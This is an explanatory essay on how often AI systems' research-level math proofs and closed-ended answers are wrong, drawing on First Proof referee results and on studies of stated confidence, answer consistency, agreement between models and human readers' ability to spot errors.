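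OpenAI's staff had consulted experts about some of the attempts and, for some problems, had picked the best of several proofs. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by mid-March, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system, though experts still disagreed about one of Google's six. Together, the two systems had at least partially solved as many as eight of the ten problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt was impressed, but also told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

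Aletheia produced both a valid and an invalid proof for problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error in the invalid proof as "highly concealed". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some of the solutions submitted for the first batch nearly impossible to vet.

### Thirty referees and thirty-nine proofs

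The organizers had not formally graded the first batch and couldn't tell how much human help the entrants had given their models. For the second batch, in June 2026, they ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems. Each had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check intermediate results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because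 of errors on OpenAI's servers, which left 39 solutions.

Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to grade the systems' solutions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees in its field. An editorial board then used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

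The line between minor and major revisions mattered most because it separated a pass from a fail. A proof with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referees judged that a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. It needed major revisions if the strategy was sound but the repair would take significant work. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

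| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed and 22 (56%) failed. Nine of the failures came from Momus, whose developers reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run. Of the other systems' 29 solutions, 13 (45%) failed. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. All four solutions to problem 4 failed.

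These rates do not generalize to mathematics as a whole. While selecting the problems, the organizers tested them on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the final ten. They also dropped two candidate problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. Typical graduate exercises would have produced far fewer failures.

Some of the failed proofs would not have misled a reader either. According to the editors' summaries, five of the 22 included a statement that the problem was not fully solved. One of these five opened with that statement but then read mostly like a complete solution. The summaries mention no such statement for most of the others.

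The referees could have made mistakes too. They had two days together, and one of them found a correct proof of problem 6 "quite difficult to check line-by-line". On problem 8, they debated whether ProofCouncil's solution deserved major revisions or rejection. The number of failures is the same either way, but it would change if all the referees had missed an error in a proof.

### Three rejected proofs

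Problem 4, by Larry Guth of MIT, is about maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge two-dimensional areas. If the first box is much thinner than the second in its shortest direction, it must be larger in some other respect, and the problem asks for a proof of a specific bound on how much larger. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution began with a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The required result followed from this theorem in a few easy steps.

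The paper is real and on a closely related subject, but it contains no such theorem. The model had restated the problem as a known result and then derived the problem from it. All three referees noticed. This is probably the easiest of the three failures for an outsider to catch, because anyone can look up Proposition 9.1, but they would still need enough geometry to rule out its being the same theorem in different notation.

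The error in the rejected solution to problem 3 is harder to spot, because much of the solution is right. In the problem, several biased coins each land heads independently with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, however the weights are divided, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

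Two cases rule out most values above 1/3. If p is between 1/2 and 1, two coins with weight 1/2 each reach a total of p only if both land heads. This has probability p², which is less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, three coins of equal weight reach p only if at least two land heads. This has probability 3p² − 2p³, which is also less than p. At p = 0.4, it is 0.352.

The UCLA system correctly excluded these values and dealt with p = 1/2 and p = 1. That left the hard part, the values up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting the problem to the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture, which has been only partly resolved in almost 40 years. They suspect that proving the inequality up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving that conjecture.

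For these values, the UCLA system relied on two lemmas that it presented as consequences of published work. The referees did not find either lemma in the cited papers. They also constructed a counterexample to the first, a "comparison theorem", so a better reference could not have repaired the proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model the UCLA system runs on, used a similar pair of lemmas in its own solution, and the referees rejected that solution too.

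Mathematicians suspect that the inequality does hold up to 1/3, so the failed proof probably reached the right set of values, and a grader with only a list of final answers would have had trouble rejecting it. ProofCouncil's solution covered far fewer values. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. This solution passed, with all three referees recommending minor revisions.

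Problem 1 concerns automorphisms, which are rearrangements of a mathematical structure's elements that preserve all the relations between them. The task was, roughly, to determine whether a structure can exist in which every automorphism has an effective definition based on some finite set of elements, but no single finite set works for all the automorphisms. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński had built such a structure out of the rational numbers under addition, but Momus tried to prove that none exists. It added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of the proof verifying it.

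Anyone who has the example can reject Momus's proof without finding the faulty step, but most people who would ask a model such a question don't have the example. Slaman and Kalociński took several days to find theirs, although one referee thought an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved the problem in a few hours.

### Careful about the easy parts

The referees repeatedly found that the models worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph cited several important works in the field, but none was relevant to the claim.

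Human mathematicians, unlike models, usually skip what their readers know and slow down where the work is hard, so readers learn to take detail as a sign that the author has thought about the difficulties. In a model's proof, detail may be very weak evidence of this. For example, one correct solution to problem 9 included the explanation "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1", which is basic algebra.

Spot checks don't work well on such proofs either. If one step in a 200-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of including the wrong step, and will otherwise be reassured by 20 sound ones. Going straight to the hardest step is much more efficient, but the reader has to know which step that is, and it may be a single sentence that looks like any other. Even good papers contain phrases like "by standard arguments", and it takes knowledge of the field to tell whether the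 standard arguments are enough.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5 shows that a small flaw can invalidate a proof. The problem was to determine whether a randomly fluctuating system has at most one invariant measure, a statistical pattern that stays the same over time. The model claimed a complete proof. Its argument needed a property to hold for every starting state, but the theorem it cited gives that property only for almost every starting state.

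In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1, even though the interval contains rational numbers such as 1/2. In problem 5, a second invariant measure could exist on the exceptional states, so the main difficulty was ruling them out. The model called this property the "key point" but then got it wrong. The editors wrote that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

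Missing citations made checking harder. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz closely enough to use its labels, but did not credit it for the argument. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 9 described results from recent papers as "standard" without citing them in the text, which made a correct proof harder to verify. Abouzaid told Howlett that one lesson of the first batch was how difficult it can be to check whether the results are correct. Some of the mistakes were ones nobody who understood the vocabulary would make, so experience with students' errors is of limited help.

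### Correct proofs and rapid progress

ProofCouncil solved problem 5, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not, with a novel argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless. Part of the argument was stronger than the corresponding part of the human solution, which took a group of specialists four to five weeks. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 7 also proved more than the other three solutions. In February, Tammy Kolda found that the best model answer to problem 10 was better than her own because it needed less computation. However, its main idea was already in a published paper that the model did not cite.

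*ProofCouncil* (2026) compares its harness with GPT-5.5 Pro on the nine problems for which both returned an answer. The harness solved six and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. Extra computation and internal checking therefore removed some of the model's errors, but three of the harness's nine answers still failed.

The third batch came four months later. Roughly thirty referees graded solutions by five systems to ten new problems, and First Proof (2026) published the results on October 14. ProofCouncil, now built mostly on newer OpenAI models, solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven with no harness, two more than GPT-5.5 Pro had in June. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

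The problems were different from those in June, and there were only ten, so one failure is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Still, the direction is clear, with the share of failed proofs from OpenAI's best public model on problems of this kind falling from five in ten in June to three in ten in October.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other three systems did worse. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems, fewer than Astra solved alone. Humanize, based on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none, and First Proof found major errors in everything Humanize submitted.

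Correctness scores in this batch could range from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A wrong proof could score below zero while a blank scored zero, so systems had a reason to withhold doubtful work. Anthropic's entry, a harness called Siege that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. Of the five solutions it submitted, two were incorrect.

In spring 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues reported expert grades for models' proofs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad in *Proof or Bluff?*. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the points, and every other model got less than 5%. That July, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a method for bringing Nemotron, a family of models with downloadable weights, to the same level. In one version,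 the model writes 128 proofs of a problem, checks each 64 times, and accepts a proof only if at least 60 of its checks are usable and every usable check finds it correct. The spring 2025 grades therefore no longer show how well models do on olympiad problems, although the amount of filtering suggests that single attempts still often fail.

Several results on famous open problems have also held up. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An explicit counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof, because anyone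 with algebra software can verify it.

A reader can't tell from successes like these how often a model's proof is right. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not." They gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and accepted only formal proofs, which rules out faulty steps. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A user who asks for an ordinary written proof of such a problem could get one with faulty steps.

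### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI said the model had completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

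The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A sign error, which is a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse, is one of the most common mistakes in mathematics. It can reverse an inequality or make two terms cancel when they should add, so a proof can reach a false result even if every later step is valid.

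By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawals and 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research mathematics. Together these make up about 2% of the manuscripts. This figure isn't comparable to the much higher failure rates in First Proof, because First Proof's referees read every solution that a system submitted, whereas OpenAI released results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it had tried. The 2% also includes only what people had found in four days.

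Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof. For the rest, someone has to read the proof closely enough to find any errors, and in some of these fields that may take specialists months.

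## Whether confidence, repetition or agreement reveals a wrong answer

First Proof's referees found errors by reading whole arguments, which takes specialists a long time. Someone without their training can use quicker checks, such as asking the model how confident it is, asking it the same question again, or putting the question to a different model. If any of these checks picked out nearly all the wrong answers, the second premise of the argument would be false. In practice, each gives some information about which answers are right but misses a particular kind of error.

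### Stated confidence

When someone asks a model how sure it is, the model generates a number, such as 95%, in the same way as the rest of its text.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy at that confidence level. To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its stated confidence is 95% on 60 of them, and it gets 54 right (90%), so the gap is 5 points. Its stated confidence is 70% on the other 40, and it gets 32 right (80%), so the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points, usually written 0.07. The model's average confidence (85%) is still close to its overall accuracy (86%), because its stated confidence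 is too high in one bin and too low in the other.

The other is discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gets 90 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the ten wrong answers from the rest. A second model might state 99% on each right answer and 98% on each wrong one. It is far too confident in its wrong answers, but sorting its answers by confidence would put all ten at the bottom.

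Someone looking for wrong answers therefore needs discrimination, but even a model with both good calibration and good discrimination leaves some errors unmarked. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 99% confidence on 900 answers and 80% on another 100. Of the 100 low-confidence answers, 20 are wrong, so checking them is well worth an expert's time. Nine of the high-confidence answers are also wrong, but the expert can't use the stated confidence to find them because it is the same for all 900.

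Recent models fall well short of this. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) gives figures for several small commercial models on mathematics problems, averaged over three benchmarks. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before and after solving each problem. The table shows results for three of the small models and Sonnet's results on logic.

| Model | Questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
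|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Mathematics | 0.181 | 0.638 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mathematics | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mathematics | 0.136 | 0.686 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before solving | Logic | 0.341 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after solving | Logic | 0.472 | 0.695 |

The last two rows are surprising. On logic, Sonnet got worse by both measures at judging its answers after working through the problems, whereas on many of the tasks solving the problem first helped, as one would expect. *Beyond Calibration* suggests that long written reasoning can produce false certainty. GPT-5.4 was no better calibrated on logic, with an error of 0.483 before solving. Calibration was better on trivia questions, where the answer is a fact to recall, so confidence seems to be a weaker signal on the multi-step questions where people would most like to have it.

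Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts and tables, with 102 scored answers per model. GPT-5.6-Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% of its answers right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but got 84.3% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-Sol but stated only 89.3%, so a person who saw just the confidence figures would have trusted Gemini more than Fable. The quiz is not an exam, and Sánchez works for a company that has an interest in auditing, but neither matters much for such a simple comparison.

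Models are far too overconfident on very hard questions, although faulty answer keys make them look worse than they are. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration on Humanity's Last Exam before and after correcting its questions and keys. (Their version of calibration error squares the gaps before averaging, so it can't be compared directly with the figures above.) On the questions whose statement or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 points to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence there had come from high-confidence answers that a bad key marked wrong. Across the whole exam, its error fell from 45 to 36. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the corrected exam, at 48.2%, and a calibration error of 49. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate (46.8%) but much better calibrated (32). Some bad keys probably remain, since more than a quarter of the questions are still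 of uncertain validity, but they would have to be very common to explain errors of this size.

Larger models tend to do better on tests of stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks models by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and on the usual definition a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time as 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367. But the Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy, so a model may score well mostly because it is seldom wrong.

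*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports the best result for stated confidence, an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 on 108 diagnostic questions. That score would make the model's confidence a very useful guide to which answers are wrong, but GPT-5 answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, so the figure is based on only six errors. GPT-5-nano, which made about 31 errors on the same questions, scored 0.644. The questions were too easy for the newer GPT-5.5, so the test could not show how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This problem will recur, because better models make fewer errors on which to test their confidence.

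A model's past record can also help make its stated confidence more accurate. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores each model's earlier tasks, the confidence it stated and whether it succeeded. For a new answer, the method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about as confident, and calculates how often it was right. It then shows the model some of this history, asks it to state its confidence again, and averages the new figure with the success rate. If a model states 90% confidence on a kind of problem it gets right 60% of the time, the method will therefore lower that figure.

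One of their illustrative records shows the sort of error this is meant to catch. The model had to decide whether the sum of aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ) is at most n/2 for any n numbers whose product is 1. It wrongly answered yes, with a stated confidence of 85% and a proof it described as having "closed cleanly". The numbers 10, 10 and 1/100 give a sum of about 1.83, which is more than 3/2. The model then stored an incorrect lesson for next time, that the bound already fails at n = 2. The bound holds there because the sum for two numbers is always exactly 1.

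With this method, discarding the least confident 10% of results raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 points on tasks where models act as agents. That is a large gain, since for a model that succeeds 80% of the time, discarding a tenth of its results using a perfect signal would add only 8.9 points. But 8.7 points is the best case, and the method needs many past answers that someone has already graded, which a student or an engineer with a single question doesn't have.

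### The same answer on repeated attempts

If a model changes its answer when someone repeats the question, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Whether a repeated answer is evidence that it is correct depends on why the model makes errors.

Consider two models that are both right 90% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of slipping on any question, independently on each attempt. If it answers three times, all three answers will be wrong on only one question in 1,000. The second model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, perhaps because it misunderstands a convention. Its three answers will all be wrong on 100 questions in 1,000. The two models have identical exam scores, but repetition exposes nearly all the first one's errors and none of the second one's. (The attempts have to be in separate conversations. Otherwise the model can see its previous answer and may simply repeat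 it.)

Errors on Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues built at Google to measure this kind of unreliability, are mostly of the first sort. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants of a task, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, but all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. So these models could do the tasks but sometimes failed, and asking again would often have revealed the failure.

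*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on consistency, at 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd to a person.

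On hard questions, more of the errors persist across attempts. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's 99 wrong answers to the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 59 were on questions it got right on another attempt, so comparing its four answers to each question would have shown that at least one was wrong. The other 40 were on ten questions that it got wrong all four times. Comparison might still have caught some of these if the four wrong answers differed. It would not have caught an error like adding the reciprocals of the symmetry factors, which the model did on every attempt. In an extreme case, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option on one question 100 times out of 100.

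Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested repetition on a much larger scale, using 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each model answered every question 50 times. Agreement among the 50 answers correlated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

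The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and no less accurate, so agreement among its answers was a better guide to whether they were right. The share of wrong answers at high agreement was 28% when it wrote out its reasoning first and 39% when it answered directly. Agreement was also a better guide on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. This makes sense, because there are many more possible wrong answers, so wrong answers are less likely to match.

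Part of the consistency came from the models' preferences for certain answer letters rather than their knowledge of science. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content through all the reorderings on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did so on 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content. Anyone repeating a multiple-choice question should therefore reorder the options each time to avoid counting a preference for a letter as evidence for an answer.

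GPT-4.1 is an old model that was not trained to reason at length, so the 48% is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such repeated answers were wrong. I would not rely on the Opus figure, though.

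Opus got only 58% of the questions right on a benchmark that Artificial Analysis has dropped because it is too easy for leading models. Something in the set-up probably lowered the model's score, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. Both problems would inflate the share of confident errors.

When a small model gives the same answer every time, that answer can still be wrong quite often. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers to each medical exam question, mainly from Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. On MedQA, all eight answers matched on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder exam, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. The model scored little better than guessing on that exam, so most of its answers would have been wrong whether or not they matched.

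Wang and colleagues then tested whether contrary evidence would change the unanimous answers. Their system searched medical texts for evidence against each one, showed it to the model and let it answer again. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers remained. When the system combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, it could lower the error rate from 13.4% to 9%, but only by setting aside 45% of the unanimous answers.

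### The same answer from different models

Asking a second model from another company should be a better check on an answer than asking the first model twice, because the second model may not make the same errors. How much better depends on how often both models get the same questions wrong.

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions in 1,000. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they will pick the same one on about three of those 10. But if the second model errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, and the two pick the same wrong option in 70% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer to about 42 questions in 1,000.

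| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different options | 7 | 18 |
| Both wrong, same option | 3 | 42 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 4.7% |

When the models' errors are correlated, an answer they agree on is more than ten times as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. The models also agree more often, on 902 questions instead of 813, so their agreement looks more reassuring even though it is less reliable.

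The 70% in the example is within the range of 64% to 74% that *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* reports for image questions, although that paper's models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5-nano) were all small. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an average of 87% across 15 models on questions about Colombian law.

Stronger models show the same pattern. Ding compared GPT-4.1's wrong answers on GPQA with those of the Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, where chance would give about five. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, where chance would give about three, but a difference that small could easily be luck. Some of these shared errors may also be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong,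 as in nearly all the resolved cases from the MMLU study.

How often two models make the same mistake varies widely from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. In the example above, that share is about 2% with independent errors and 30% with correlated ones. For four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Two models of very unequal accuracy will also score low, even if their errors aren't independent. A person who picks two models without knowing how their errors overlap could be getting a lot of extra evidence from their agreement or almost none.

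Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines a related task, in which models judge which of two responses is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a downloadable one was only 0.07. Across all six leading models it was 0.44, and by a standard formula, six such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. The experiment doesn't show why this happens. Perhaps good models no longer make the easy errors, and those that remain are on questions that mislead all of them.

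Another limit on adding more models is that sometimes all of them are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Some of those 17 may reflect errors in the grading or the answer key, because the best single score was 83.6%, which is low for problems that leading models now usually solve.

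Chen also found no multiple-choice GPQA question that all the models missed. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, all the models missed the same ten (12.7%). With dozens of models and four options, some weak model will usually guess the right letter, so the multiple-choice result is less reassuring than it looks. But Chen counted how often all the models were wrong, not how often they gave the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differed, a person comparing them would have known that something was wrong.

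The reliability of a large panel of models can't be estimated from how its members behave in pairs. Suppose three models each miss half the questions, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. Given those figures, all three might miss the same quarter of the questions, or there might be no question that all three miss. Chen proves a general version of this and finds that on MATH-500 an estimate based on pairs predicts less than half as many joint failures as occurred. To find out how reliable a panel's unanimous answers are, one has to count how many are wrong on questions with known answers.

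Agreement is even harder to interpret on proof questions, because matching conclusions are no evidence that the proofs are correct and a reader has to compare the arguments. The arguments can share a flaw too. For example, two of the rejected solutions to First Proof's coin problem contained unsupported lemmas.

### Disagreement as an alarm

There is still a good case for using these signals. When two models give different answers to a closed-answer question, at least one is wrong, unless the answers are equivalent, such as two ways of writing the same formula. People need no training to notice the disagreement, and a second answer costs very little.

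In the correlated example, the two models disagree on 98 of 1,000 questions, and the first model is wrong on 58 of those. An expert who checked only the first model's answers to those 98 questions would find errors in more than half of them, compared with an expected 10% if the answers were picked at random. Among the 902 answers that match, the error rate is 4.7%.

Comparing models' answers works less well for choosing the right answer than for flagging doubtful ones. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them. Chen found much the same with panels of three, where voting did worse on average than the best member, by 10 points on harder questions and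 2 points on easier ones. Disagreement from even a minority of models is therefore a reason to check a question more closely.

Comparing the two models' answers can't reveal the 42 errors on which they agree. The imaginary expert from the first section, who catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, would catch about 34 of these errors and reject about 17 right answers. That is still a gain if a wrong answer does more harm than a discarded right one. But the expert would have to read all 902 matching answers, or about 27 for each error caught, compared with about two among the disagreements.

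## Whether readers notice a wrong answer

Comparing models' answers misses the errors that the models share. A reader still has to decide whether to believe those answers, and that reader is often a student or a professional working outside their own field. The third premise is that readers without expertise accept some of the wrong answers.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Let a be a reader's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, and r the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the reader turns down. If the model's error rate is p, the share of correct verdicts is

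1 − p·a − (1 − p)·r.

If a model is right 95% of the time, the rate at which a reader rejects right answers affects their overall accuracy nineteen times as much as the rate at which they accept wrong ones. A reader who catches 80% of the errors but rejects 10% of the right answers scores 89.5%, while a reader who accepts everything scores 95%. Experimenters therefore usually show people about as many wrong answers as right ones, or report the two rates separately.

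### Error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues use the term "error verifiability" for how well a model's explanation helps a reader tell whether its answer is right. To measure it, they collect verdicts on the answer alone and then verdicts on the answer with its explanation. The answer can be right or wrong, and so can the verdict on the answer alone, which gives four cases:

- a wrong answer that the rater accepted without the explanation
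- a wrong answer that the rater rejected without the explanation
- a right answer that the rater rejected without the explanation
- a right answer that the rater accepted without the explanation

For each of the four cases, Zhu and colleagues calculate how often the verdict is correct once the rater has the explanation. The balanced score, v_bal, is the average of these four rates. It is 1 if the verdicts are always correct and about 0.5 if they are no better than guesses. A good explanation has to lead raters to correct their mistaken verdicts and keep their correct ones.

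Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems, drawn from a set of 40 answers, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. Their verdicts were 83.6% accurate without the explanation and 80.9% accurate with it. If everyone gave all 16 verdicts, that is a difference of four verdicts out of 152, which could easily be chance. The explanations may have done no harm, but they don't seem to have helped.

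These students were probably better than average at the task, because to take part they had to pass a test that involved judging a model's solutions and finding the faulty steps. But they had no scratch paper and at most four minutes per answer, so they might have done better under normal conditions. Zhu and colleagues don't report false acceptances and false rejections separately, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers the students accepted.

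Zhu and colleagues could not collect enough human verdicts to compare explanations from different models, so they used three small language models as raters. On the answers with explanations, these raters agreed moderately with the students, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives their results for two models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

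| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 56.3% | 83.3% |
| Correct verdicts with the explanation: | | |
| Wrong answer, accepted without it | 47.9% | 5.2% |
| Wrong answer, rejected without it | 84.4% | 27.5% |
| Right answer, rejected without it | 40.5% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, accepted without it | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| v_bal | 0.654 | 0.563 |

DeepSeek-V3 was much more accurate than OLMo2-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, but its errors were much harder to catch. Raters who had rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers still rejected it only 27.5% of the time after seeing the explanation. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest v_bal.

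This result should be read with some caution. A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on questions that are also harder for the rater. Sorting answers by the verdict raters gave without the explanation corrects for some of this, but probably not all. The raters could also write out some reasoning before judging an answer without its explanation, but had to judge the explained answer immediately. That may account for some of the rejections lost when the explanation was shown, but not for the gap between the two models, since the procedure was the same for both.

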